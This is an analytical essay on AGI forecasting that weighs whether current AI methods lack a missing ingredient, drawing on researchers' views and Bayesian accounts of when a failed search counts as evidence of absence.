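Demski's more serious worry was that "creativity" might become a name for whatever AI cannot do yet. Each time a model did something that looked creative, a sceptic could decide that it had not been creative after all.

TsviBT has partly guarded against this by saying in advance what would and would not change his view. He would not be very surprised if self-driving cars and other robots soon worked well, or if AI took over jobs like managing vending machines. His timelines would probably shorten somewhat if someone matched GPT-4 using a tiny fraction of its training text, and they would shorten a great deal if models started to originate interesting concepts.

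A commenter on TsviBT's 2023 essay suggested a more precise test. Developers would build a system that had never seen any human mathematics, give it only the basic axioms of set theory, and see whether it could solve more than 95% of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. TsviBT agreed that this would be "really crazy to see". He was much less sure what he would conclude if the system solved 25%. He thought some problems might be "algebraic", meaning solvable through a lot of manipulation without inventing new concepts, and he did not trust himself to identify them in advance.

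The same difficulty came up when AI systems solved some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A reader asked TsviBT whether this had changed his mind, and he answered, "Very little / hard to evaluate." He had not studied the results, but said he would be alarmed if mathematicians began taking many concepts straight from models' reasoning and using them in further theory. He added that even this might not be mind-blowing, because models might be able to find such concepts without much progress towards general intelligence.

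He may be right, since chess once looked like a test of general intelligence and turned out not to be one. But if he can reclassify each success after it happens, no single result can refute him. His view can still become less plausible over time. If models keep doing things he expected to need originary thought, then either those things did not need it or the models have some of it. The more often this happens, the fewer abilities remain that would require the missing ideas.

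### Ideas that someone may already have

Sutskever also believes that something is missing, but he does not claim ignorance of what it is. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, highlighted his complaint to Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and took the theme of the November 2025 interview to be that AGI has to live in the real world and learn from it. Sutskever argued that even a human being is not an AGI by the usual standard, since any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge.

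Some people took the interview to mean that scaling was finished. Within days, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would continue to be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Although The Decoder described this as walking back his comments, it seems closer to a restatement, because he had told Patel that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming everything. He expects models to keep improving, so better models are not in themselves evidence against him. Evidence against him would be a model, produced by scaling alone, that learned unfamiliar work as reliably as a person.

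Outsiders hear nothing about a missing idea whether nobody has thought of it or someone is keeping it private. If a company already has the idea, it only needs to test and build it, which could take a few years, but nobody can predict how long it will take to think of an idea that no one has yet. If the people most likely to find a missing ingredient have commercial reasons to hide it, the public's failure to name one is also weaker evidence that none exists.

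But Sutskever's ideas may not be the right ones. They have not faced public criticism, and he runs a company whose value depends partly on people believing that he has them. TsviBT has looked at some proposals for building AGI and reports, from what he admits is limited experience, that ideas people could know to be sufficient are neither widespread nor obvious. Sutskever helped develop current methods and had every opportunity to see how far they would go, so his testimony is some evidence that they fall short, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone has found what would fix them.

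### How many researchers agree

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report it published in March 2025. About two-thirds of them worked in universities. Seventy-six percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

This shows that doubts about scaling were common among researchers, but not that the doubters agreed with TsviBT. Someone who thinks AI lacks only continual learning would give the same answer as someone who thinks it lacks five ideas that nobody has had. So would someone who took "current approaches" to mean pretraining and expected reinforcement learning to supply what was missing. The respondents also answered before the models of late 2025 and 2026 existed. Asking the doubters to write down what they think is missing would be more informative. If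 most of them wrote the same thing, that would suggest a known gap, whereas widely varied answers and many blanks would be closer to what TsviBT expects.

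## The case that something is missing and research will supply it

Someone who doubts that scaling alone will produce AGI can still expect AGI soon if they think researchers will find what is missing by then. Demis Hassabis holds this view. He co-founded DeepMind, ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, and is now chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Interviewers have repeatedly asked him what current systems lack, and his answers have changed as the systems improved.

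### Hassabis's changing list

| Date | What he said was missing | Time to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency, inventing hypotheses | Three to five years |
| January 2026 | Continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, long-term reasoning and planning, world models, original invention | Five to ten years |
| April 2026 | Continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, consistency, interesting new hypotheses | About 2030 |
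| October 2026 | Discoveries like Einstein's | Two to three years |

By January 2026, after reasoning models had become common, "reasoning" had narrowed to "long-term reasoning". Hassabis was still dissatisfied with the models' reasoning. In an April interview transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), he described playing chess against Google's Gemini and reading its reasoning. Sometimes Gemini identified a move as a blunder, found nothing better and played it anyway. He thought one or two tweaks might be enough to fix this.

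Hassabis then added continual learning to the list. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, quotes him as saying that nobody had yet found a technique for changing the model itself as people use it. Continual learning may partly be a new name for what he had called long-term memory. In January 2026 he mentioned planning but not consistency, and in April he mentioned consistency again but not planning. These were spoken answers, so an omission doesn't mean that he thought researchers had solved the problem.

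Demis Hassabis has consistently included original discovery among the abilities AI lacks. In January 2025 he asked whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that he was still using Einstein as his test in October 2026, when he asked whether an AI could reach the discoveries of 1905 from what people knew in 1901.

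In January 2026 he said that AGI might take "one or two more big breakthroughs", and he leaned towards thinking that scaling existing ideas would not be enough. By April he put the odds that it would be enough at about 50-50, and he did not think more than two big ideas were missing. He gave no reason for that limit. Several gaps may share one cause, and some may need only engineering, but a forecaster who takes seriously the possibility that two ideas are missing should also give some weight to the possibility that three are.

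His forecast moved further away during 2025 and then much closer, though his list hardly got shorter. In an October 2026 Mint profile, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he says, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes some of his confidence to progress with AI agents. It also reports that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously.

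One critic of his earlier forecasts pointed out that several of these problems are decades old (researchers were publishing on hierarchical reinforcement learning in the early 1990s) and suggested forecasting them one at a time. If four problems each have an 80% chance of being solved by some date, and are independent, the chance that all four are solved by then is 41%. They are probably not independent, since one advance could solve several. Still, anyone who thinks AGI requires solving the whole list can expect AGI by that date only if they expect every problem to be solved by then.

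### World models and continual learning

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has long argued that AI needs a world model, a learned simulation that a system can use to predict the results of its actions and so make plans. He doesn't think a system can get an adequate one by learning to predict text. Hassabis agrees that world models are essential. His example is a person who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years, a kind of planning that current systems cannot do. He regards Google's video generator, Veo, as a step towards a world model because it captures something of how liquids and objects behave.

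Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he rejected LeCun's view of large models as "some kind of dead end". He is sure they will be a key component of AGI and is unsure only whether they will be all of it. So two people who both say that AI needs world models may disagree about whether to extend LLMs or replace them, which would take very different amounts of work.

Patel made a detailed case for continual learning in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He compared the way users have to teach an LLM to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes. Models do adapt during a session, and when Patel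 rewrites a bad paragraph, the next suggestion is often good, but this learning disappears when the session ends. A written summary keeps some of it but can lose the reasons behind a decision.

He could see no obvious way to build continual learning into LLMs. Even so, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does, because seven years is a long time in this field and GPT-1 was only seven years old. In that essay he rated models five out of ten on his own editing tasks, and when he spoke to Amodei eight months later he rated them seven. Models therefore improved a good deal without continual learning on the tasks he uses to show that it matters, though not enough for him to stop hiring people.

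Greenblatt replied that the difference is a matter of degree. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models judge their own work less reliably than people and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. If he is right, continual learning is a missing ingredient only if the extra attempts cost too much. Hassabis is more critical of the other substitute, a very large context window. People use it to store everything, including what is unimportant or wrong, and the system still has to find the relevant item. He added that a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video.

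Sutton puts LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and thinks part of the remedy already exists. A network that keeps training tends to lose old skills as it gains new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers this "totally curable" with ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

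### "We just need X"

TsviBT distrusts claims that AGI needs only one more thing. In his example, someone argues that existing algorithms can learn anything given enough data. Human data is running out, but self-play generates unlimited data, so the person concludes that self-play will soon lead to AGI. Self-play did give AlphaZero an endless supply of games at a suitable level of difficulty, because its opponent improved whenever it did, but it was playing a board game with fixed rules and a clear winner. TsviBT thinks its success gives little reason to believe that researchers are close to the richer self-play of children and of evolution.

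He argues more generally that the first useful version of something is rarely the most powerful one. When a paper works out some version of X, people who were waiting for X may conclude that nothing now stands in the way of AGI, even though they had imagined something far more capable than what the paper describes.

The history of continual learning is a good example. Hassabis, who studied memory for his doctorate, explains in StationLM that the brain fits new knowledge into old partly by replaying important episodes during sleep. DeepMind borrowed this idea for DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games partly by replaying its own successful attempts. He has also cited AlphaZero and similar systems as having learned this way, though only in games. Someone who believed in 2013 that AI just needed to replay its memories could have said that the missing ingredient had been supplied,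 yet in 2026 Hassabis agreed with his interviewer that developers were still handling new information with "duct tape".

Patel expects this to happen again, with companies releasing a broken early version of continual learning well before anything that learns as a person does. That would give forecasters some warning, but it also means that a company's announcement of continual learning would be poor evidence that the gap has closed. On the other hand, a weak version of X might be enough for AGI if Greenblatt is right that models can make up for inefficient learning with more computing power and more practice.

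### Companies that change their methods

Other people expect researchers to find what is missing, but don't base this on any particular candidate. Demski's main reason is that AI companies have already changed their methods twice. OpenAI added training on human feedback with ChatGPT in November 2022, and training on checkable answers with its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Demski had thought the leading companies might be too committed to one approach to innovate when its returns diminished, but he changed his mind after o1. He counted two big changes in about four years and asked what people should expect in the next four.

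Demski's argument doesn't depend on knowing what the next method will be, and the changes he describes did happen. But there are only two, and neither required a very deep new idea. Reinforcement learning was decades old by 2022, and in both cases developers kept the language model and changed how they trained it. Patel observed that training a model on checkable problems looks simple in retrospect, yet by his count it took two years after GPT-4's release to get it working.

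AI companies are good at taking a known idea and making it work on a huge scale within a few years. If AI lacks only continual learning, which researchers have worked on for decades, that is the skill the companies need. Their record is much weaker evidence that they can come up with an idea nobody has had, which TsviBT thinks AGI requires.

### Many people are looking

A related argument is that so many teams are trying to build AGI that one of them will succeed unless some obstacle is too hard for them all. TsviBT compares this to a market, where people will usually work out how to do something if it is feasible, and he calls the argument "kind of true". Hassabis makes a version of it for his own company. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, he estimated that Google and DeepMind had made about 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, and he said he would back them to make any that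 were still missing. In another Versolexis transcript, he says that half of their effort goes into scaling and half into innovation.

Those figures are his own estimates about his employer. More searchers also help less if they all look in the same places, as TsviBT thinks they mostly do. A reader asked him whether these people would turn to the theory of intelligence once scaling stopped producing progress. He agreed that some would, which is why he considers AGI more likely to arrive in 2037 than in 2027. He also thought many might keep making small improvements or leave the field.

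A stall could also reduce funding for the search. Demski thinks the rapid growth in computing clusters cannot continue beyond 2030 unless something extreme happens, and that investors might lose confidence sooner. That would leave AI companies dependent on revenue from their existing products. The search is well funded largely because investors expect current methods to pay off. A forecaster who thinks those methods lack something important can't assume that this funding will last until someone finds it.

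### Whack-a-mole

Mateusz's argument that LLMs probably have shortcomings nobody has described yet came from debates about whether AI will kill everyone. In those debates, missing a single danger would be fatal, so an optimist needs a general solution prepared in advance, rather than a remedy for each danger as a pessimist names it. Mateusz thought Demski, likewise, should not expect superintelligence soon unless someone had a systematic understanding of intelligence that dealt with every shortcoming in advance.

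Hassabis's list gives some support to the expectation of further shortcomings, because continual learning joined it only after models had improved in other ways.

Demski replied that a safety researcher who overlooks one problem in a superintelligent system may not get another chance, whereas capability research is "whack-a-mole with infinite retries". He is right, and his point is a good answer to the claim that nobody can build AGI without a complete theory of intelligence.

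Being able to retry is a poor answer to the claim that AGI will not come soon. Each retry takes time and money, and someone who expects many undiscovered problems should expect solving them to take a long time. Retrying also works best when a failure suggests what to change, but a failed experiment can show researchers that one method doesn't work without giving them any idea which method would.

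Demski also argued that people need not finish the game, because LLMs might become good enough at AI research to "take the mallet". TsviBT objected that if models do more and more tasks without becoming much more creative, they will not do much creative science. He asked whether Demski was claiming that AI can reach AGI without creativity, that it is becoming creative, or both. Demski had argued for both. He thought that models were already slightly creative and would become more so as they grew, and that an explosion of progress within five years did not mainly depend on creativity.

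### The accounting mistake

The argument from many searchers is that somebody will find the missing idea because many people are looking for it. Using this argument to show that the field already has the ideas it needs is what TsviBT calls an accounting mistake. If everyone in the field reasoned this way, nobody would look for the missing idea, and the expectation that somebody will find it would be false.

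Let *s* be the probability that current ideas are sufficient. Let *f* be the probability that, if they are not, researchers will find what is missing and build AGI with it by some date. If we assume that engineers would finish by that date with sufficient ideas, then

*P*(AGI by that date) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

Suppose *s* is 30% and *f* is 50%, so the probability of AGI is 65%. The accounting mistake is to treat that 65% as the chance that current ideas are sufficient, which is still 30%. A forecaster who does this and then allows for future discoveries will count the same discoveries twice and arrive at 82.5%.

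The argument still holds if it is only a claim about *f*. Hassabis and Demski both avoid the mistake. Hassabis gives about even odds that current techniques need a big new idea, and he treats his company's ability to find one separately. Demski readily agrees that LLMs have serious shortcomings and bases his forecast on how quickly people will fix them.

To defend a high value of *f*, a forecaster has to show that researchers have found comparable ideas quickly. Demski is thinking of changes as big as training on human feedback, which have come every couple of years, while TsviBT is thinking of ideas as important as gradient descent, which come far less often. The two probabilities also depend on different evidence. If progress stalls and a new method revives it, we should become more confident that researchers can supply what is missing and less confident that the earlier methods would have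 been enough.

### What automated research would add

AI systems that do research could raise *f*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, has said that models are helping to build their successors and that this is driving the recent gains (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). Demski expects AI to take over the laborious parts of research, leaving engineers more time to think, so that major changes in method come faster and faster.

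Kokotajlo gave the same reason for disagreeing with Patel about continual learning. He thought it had an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up research so much around then that an idea which seemed due in 2032 would arrive in 2028 instead. He imagined that developers would start with a crude version, retraining a model every week, and later every day, on records of its recent work.

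How much automation helps depends on which part of the work is slow. Suppose a discovery would take ten years, with six spent on programming and experiments and four on thinking of the right idea. If AI makes the programming and experiments ten times faster, the discovery takes 4.6 years, a little less than half as long. Even if both were instant, it would take four. TsviBT doubts that automation will make progress towards AGI much more than twice as fast. He thinks the important ideas come from a long struggle with a problem, and that a researcher with ten times as much spare time would not have ten times as many of them.

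He also thinks that AI companies are mostly working on the wrong things. "If you work on not-the-thing 3x faster, so what?" he asked Demski. He may be underrating one benefit of speed. A company will try few strange ideas when each experiment takes a team several months, but it could try hundreds if AI ran each one in a day. It might instead use all the extra capacity to refine products that already sell, and AI researchers trained on the existing literature may overlook the same ideas that human researchers have.

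Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns from experience as efficiently as the best people do. An AI that still learned inefficiently could then help researchers find out how to make it learn better, if that depended mainly on running enough experiments. But if AI can't come up with original ideas, people would still have to think of the experiments worth running.

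## When failing to find something is evidence that it is not there

Nobody has shown that AGI needs any of the proposed missing ingredients. How strongly this suggests that no ingredient is missing depends on when failing to find something is evidence that it does not exist.

### Ghosts and side effects

Logic textbooks often list the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. The usual example is the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. But the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects can be a good one. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) concluded that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) extended this account to circular arguments and slippery slopes, and held that arguments of the same form can be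 strong or weak depending on their content.

An argument from ignorance is strong when the search was a good one. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) treats a drug trial as a test with some sensitivity, the chance that it will detect a harmful effect if the drug has one. Suppose a drug is as likely to be toxic as safe, and a trial detects 60% of toxic drugs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A clean result raises the probability that the drug is safe from 50% to 70%. If the trial detected 95% of toxic drugs, a clean result would raise it to 95%.

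Some philosophers say the ghost argument fails because it shifts the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this only labels the argument as weak. They say it is weak because we doubt our tests could detect ghosts and thought ghosts unlikely to begin with. Their reply also applies to the dispute over short AI timelines, in which each side thought the other had the burden of proof. Assigning the burden to one side would not show how likely researchers were to have found a missing ingredient.

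### Bayes' rule and the identification probability

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. In words, multiply the earlier probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. Let *M* be the hypothesis that current methods lack something AGI requires, and let *F* be the fact that nobody has shown any candidate to be necessary. If the vertical bar means "given", then

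*P*(*M* | *F*) = *P*(*F* | *M*) × *P*(*M*) / [*P*(*F* | *M*) × *P*(*M*) + *P*(*F* | not *M*) × *P*(not *M*)]

If nothing is missing, nobody can show that a missing ingredient is necessary, so *P*(*F* | not *M*) is 1. (This ignores the possibility that researchers might accept a mistaken proof.) The other number, *P*(*F* | *M*), depends on how good the search has been. The identification probability, *d*, is the chance that a missing ingredient, if there is one, would by now have been identified and shown to be necessary. It is the sensitivity of the whole field, considered as a test for missing ingredients. *P*(*F* | *M*) is then 1 − *d*, and the rule becomes

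*P*(*M* | *F*) = (1 − *d*) × *P*(*M*) / [1 − *d* × *P*(*M*)]

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 0.7 probability that something is missing and thinks there is a 0.5 probability of identifying it if it is. Failing to identify anything then lowers the probability that something is missing from 0.7 to (1 − 0.5) × 0.7 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.35 / 0.65, or about 0.54. A higher identification probability would lower it further. All these numbers are illustrative.

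| Identification probability | Probability that something is missing, given *F* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 |

Two forecasters can therefore start from the same place, learn the same fact, and reasonably end up far apart.

The starting probability has to be the one the forecaster would assign without knowing that the search had failed. Most people in this debate have known about the failure for years, and their present estimates probably account for it. If they applied the rule to those estimates, they would count the failure twice.

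### A failed search never counts in favour

The calculation is simpler in odds. A probability of 0.7 is odds of 7 to 3, and *F* multiplies those odds by 1 − *d*. Since 1 − *d* is at most 1, *F* can't raise the probability of *M*. If a missing ingredient had any chance of being identified by now, *F* lowers the probability of *M*, perhaps by very little.

So it is a mistake to treat the failure to name a missing ingredient as a sign that one exists. The failure can raise the probability that something especially obscure is missing, but only because it so greatly lowers the probability of more obvious candidates, and the total probability that something is missing still falls. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted on Econlib, gives a proof of the general point. Our present probability for a hypothesis must be the average of its probability if we see a certain sign and its probability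 if we don't, weighted by how likely we are to see the sign. If seeing the sign would raise the probability, not seeing it must lower it.

This contradicts the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used the saying in 2002 when United Nations inspectors had failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The philosopher Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the saying is false in cases like this one. The inspectors were more likely to find suspicious buildings if the weapons existed, so their failure to find any was evidence that the weapons did not exist. He adds that someone must have looked, because a person who never checks the snow outside her cabin learns nothing about bears from not having seen any tracks.

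Stephens does not say how strong the evidence is, and it can be extremely weak. Elliott Sober's *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) discusses fossils. If two species share an ancestor, animals intermediate between them once lived, but very few animals become fossils, and people have dug up only some of those. Suppose the chance of having found an intermediate fossil by now is 1%. Failing to find one then multiplies the odds of common ancestry by 0.99, which barely changes them. A critic who treats the gap as strong evidence against evolution is assuming that people have searched much more thoroughly than they have.

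### Evidence that could support a missing ingredient

If failure to name a missing ingredient can't support the view that one exists, people who hold that view need other evidence. A persistent failure of AI systems could provide it. Suppose a new model does well at jobs that take a person a day but usually fails at projects that take several months. Researchers list the causes they can think of, such as too little memory, too few long projects in the training data, and the model's poor checking of its own work. They give these causes a combined probability of 0.7 and assign the remaining 0.3 to the catch-all, the hypothesis that the cause is something not on the list.

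Developers then apply all the listed remedies. If the true cause was on the list, the gap will probably close, but there is a 0.2 chance that it remains because somebody applied the right remedy badly or not strongly enough. If the cause was not on the list, assume that the gap remains for certain. When it does remain, the probability of the catch-all becomes

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.3 / 0.44 ≈ 0.68

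The probability of the catch-all has more than doubled without anyone having to describe what is in it. A person can reasonably come to believe in an unknown requirement this way. But the gap had a 56% chance of closing, which would have reduced the catch-all's probability to zero. Amodei's examples of barriers that dissolved are roughly cases in which critics expected a gap to persist and it closed, although the critics had usually named the barrier.

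The 0.68 depends heavily on how thoroughly developers tried the remedies. If there was a 0.8 chance that the gap would remain even with the right cause on the list, the probability of the catch-all rises only from 0.3 to 0.35. A sceptic who points to something that models have failed at for years should therefore say what developers did to fix it. If they mostly ignored it, the continued failure is only weak evidence that the cause is missing from the list.

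The catch-all also includes causes other than missing ideas, such as a software fault, a badly designed test or a shortage of computing power, so 0.68 is not the probability that AGI needs a new idea. The original 0.3 is hard to defend because nobody can examine unlisted causes to see how plausible they are. Researchers can partly address this problem by checking how often earlier lists left out the right cause. When a round of remedies fails, they will also usually think of new causes, and some of the catch-all's probability then moves to those causes.

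### Wykstra and the problem of evil

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about when failing to see something supports the conclusion that it isn't there. William Rowe started from suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a fawn being burned in a forest fire and taking days to die. He could think of no greater good that would justify God in permitting it, so he inferred that there was none, and therefore that God does not exist.

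Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, objected to the step from "I see no such good" to "there appears to be no such good". He proposed that a person can take this step only if she can reasonably believe that things would probably look different to her if the good existed. He called this the Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access, or CORNEA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* explains that philosophers call Rowe's step a "noseeum inference" after noseeums, biting insects so small that campers seldom find them in a tent even when they know the insects are there.

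Wykstra then argued that people should not expect to see God's reasons, much as a small child should not expect to understand its parents'. Rowe seems to have accepted the condition and rejected only this claim. Both sides of the dispute over missing ingredients could likewise agree that the lack of a proven ingredient is strong evidence only if researchers would probably have found one had it existed, and still disagree about whether they would have.

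Justin McBrayer has argued that CORNEA is too strict. According to Wykstra and Perrine in *Foundations of skeptical theism*, he objects that CORNEA resembles the rule that evidence for a belief must be something we would not have if the belief were false, and that good inductive evidence often breaks this rule. For example, someone who posts a letter has good reason to think it will arrive, but she would have the same evidence if it were going to get lost.

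Wykstra and Perrine reply by reading the condition as a claim about probability. Suppose people post half the letters they write, and 99% of posted letters arrive. For every letter lost in the post, about 100 were never posted. So if we know only that a letter didn't arrive, it was very probably never posted. Posting is therefore good evidence of arrival, even though a sender can't tell a lost letter from one that arrived. The reply seems right, and it defends one kind of argument for scaling. Past gaps that closed with more computation would have closed even if the next one needs a new idea, but they can still be evidence about the next one.

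Read this way, the condition limits how much a failed search can show. Perrine's *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism* shows that evidence strong enough to raise a hypothesis's probability from 0.5 or lower to 0.99 must have had less than a 50% chance of turning up if the hypothesis were false. That limit is enough for his purposes, but Bayes' rule gives a tighter one of about 1%. So a forecaster who starts at even odds can't become 99% sure that nothing is missing just because nobody has proved that something is, unless the identification probability is about 99%. None of the forecasters who expect scaling to be enough has argued for a figure that high.

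### How likely was the field to have found it?

Many people have strong reasons to look for what AI lacks. A researcher who identified it could become famous, and a company that used it first could make a lot of money. The search also gets easier as models improve, as continual learning showed. Millions of people use the models every day and complain about their failures.

The number of searchers can be misleading, however. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each have a 0.2% chance of identifying a missing ingredient. If they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

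1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 0.86

If the researchers belong to ten schools of thought, and everyone in a school looks in the same places and overlooks the same things, there are in effect only ten independent searchers, and the chance of success falls to about 2%. The real figure must be between these extremes, since researchers share textbooks, benchmarks and hardware but still disagree about a lot. TsviBT thinks they are much closer to the ten-school case.

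Many people who work in AI are not looking for missing ingredients, so it would be wrong to count everyone in the field as having looked and found nothing. An engineer who makes a model cheaper to run, for example, is not testing whether AGI needs a new idea. Engineers can still stumble on a missing ingredient in their ordinary work, and a failed project sometimes shows where one might be.

Secrecy weakens the evidence further. In one of Stephens's examples, a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin. Anyone who knows this can't conclude from clean snow that no bear has come. Sutskever's undisclosed ideas are a little like covered tracks, but people change jobs and talk, and a company with a decisive idea would eventually want to sell something based on it. So secrecy can hide a discovery for a few years much more easily than for a few decades. Secrecy also matters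 less to people inside the companies, who can reasonably draw a stronger conclusion from not having heard of anything.

Nobody knows how many of the possibilities researchers have examined. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic whose organiser reports that a colleague, Smith, hasn't said he is not coming. This is almost no evidence that Smith is coming if no one has replied yet, but if everyone has replied, he must be coming. Between these extremes, our confidence should rise with the number of replies. In one experiment, they asked people to judge similar arguments about library catalogues, medical notes, newspaper archives and train timetables. Participants treated silence differently across these cases. They gave an average rating of 6.2 out of 10 to the argument that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not indicate otherwise.

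An organiser can compare the replies with her guest list, but AI researchers have no list of all the possible ideas about intelligence. They can list the failures they have seen, but that list is incomplete because a system that can't finish a week's work never gets far enough to show how it would fail on a year-long task.

Whether anyone could describe the missing ingredient in advance depends on what it is. Before anyone built an aeroplane, people could say that it needed a light and powerful engine. But before anyone thought of natural selection, people could only have said that biology lacked an explanation of why animals suit their surroundings so well. AI may lack ingredients of both kinds. If a description like "learns as efficiently as a person" counts as naming an ingredient, people have already named several. If only the underlying idea counts, naming the ingredient is almost the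 same as discovering it.

This is a problem for anyone who infers a lot from *F*. The most convincing way to show that an idea matters is to build a system that uses it, and once that system works, other developers copy it. The idea then becomes part of current methods, so anything still missing is, almost by definition, something nobody has yet shown to work. In every year of AI's history, a sceptic could have been right that something was missing and still have lacked proof. One exception is that a mathematician might prove that a whole class of networks can't feasibly perform some necessary task, whatever developers train them on. But such proofs are difficult because they have to rule out every feasible substitute.

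For these reasons, the identification probability is likely well below one half. Any exact figure is a guess, but values between 0.1 and 0.3 would move a forecaster who starts at 0.7 to between 0.68 and 0.62. The evidence would be much stronger if nobody could suggest a plausible candidate, because proposing one is much easier than proving it necessary. But researchers have suggested many, so forecasters who want to use this stronger evidence would first have to show that none of them is plausible.

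## How the No Alternatives Argument applies, and why difficulty weakens it

Theoretical physicists had been fairly sure since the mid-1980s that the Higgs particle existed, although experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, didn't announce its discovery until 2012. In a post for Oxford University Press's blog, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger explain that physicists were confident because nothing else seemed able to make particle physics consistent. String theorists, who have no experimental confirmation, defend their theory in a similar way. Both groups use the No Alternatives Argument, which is that a theory is more likely to be right if people have searched long and hard for alternatives and found none.

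The No Alternatives Argument closely resembles the claim that AI probably lacks nothing because nobody has shown that it lacks anything specific. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) proves that failing to find alternatives to a theory supports the theory if a few assumptions hold. Its model treats the difficulty of the search as a separate variable. A single probability of identifying a missing ingredient instead averages over easy and hard searches, so it doesn't show what a failure implies about difficulty.

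### The theorem

Suppose scientists have a theory *H* that solves some problem. The model has four variables:

- *T*: whether *H* is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations
- *Y*: the number of alternatives to *H* that meet the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about some future experiments
- *D*: the difficulty of finding an alternative, which depends on the problem, the cleverness of the scientists and the resources they have
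- *F*: the scientists' failure to find an alternative

Dawid and colleagues don't count two theories as different if they make the same predictions or differ only in a detail, such as the value of one number. Otherwise anyone could produce endless alternatives by changing that number. Particle physicists used the argument at this general level. They trusted the Higgs mechanism but had no particular confidence in any one version of it.

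The proof needs five assumptions:

1. If we already know how many alternatives exist, learning that scientists have failed to find one doesn't change the probability that *H* is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. At a given difficulty, a larger number of alternatives never makes failure more likely. For a given number of alternatives, greater difficulty never makes failure less likely.
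4. A larger number of alternatives never makes *H* more likely to be adequate.
5. The number of alternatives makes a real difference somewhere. For at least two possible numbers, the larger one makes failure less likely at some level of difficulty and also makes *H* less likely to be adequate.

From these it follows that *P*(*T* | *F*) is greater than *P*(*T*), so the failed search raises the probability that the theory is adequate.

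To prove this, Dawid and colleagues calculate how far the probability of *T* and *F* together exceeds *P*(*T*) × *P*(*F*). Any positive excess means that *F* supports *T*. Let *y*(*i*) be the probability that there are *i* alternatives, and *d*(*j*) the probability that the difficulty is *j*. Let *t*(*i*) be the probability that *H* is adequate if there are *i* alternatives, and *f*(*i*, *j*) the probability of failure if there are *i* alternatives and the difficulty is *j*. After some rearrangement, the excess is

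½ × Σ *d*(*j*) × *y*(*i*) × *y*(*k*) × [*t*(*i*) − *t*(*k*)] × [*f*(*i*, *j*) − *f*(*k*, *j*)]

where the sum runs over every level of difficulty and every pair of different numbers *i* and *k*. If *i* is the smaller number, neither bracket can be negative, because of the fourth and third assumptions. If *i* is the larger number, neither bracket can be positive. The product of the brackets is therefore never negative, and the fifth assumption guarantees that at least one term is positive. In other words, adequacy and failure both become less likely as the number of alternatives grows, so learning of one makes the other more likely.

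For example, suppose there are either no alternatives or five, with equal probability. If there are none, *H* has a 0.9 chance of being adequate and the search is certain to fail. If there are five, *H* has a 0.2 chance of being adequate and the search has a 0.5 chance of failing. The probability that *H* is adequate is 0.55 before the search and 0.67 after it fails. If the search had a 0.99 chance of failing even when there were five alternatives, its failure would raise the probability only from 0.550 to 0.552.

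The theorem covers both cases because it concerns only the direction of the change. Dawid and colleagues write in their blog post that the increase may be substantial or may "only be a tiny little bit". A reader objected that people who could think of no alternative to a moving sun were still wrong. They were, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because a theory can become more probable and still be false.

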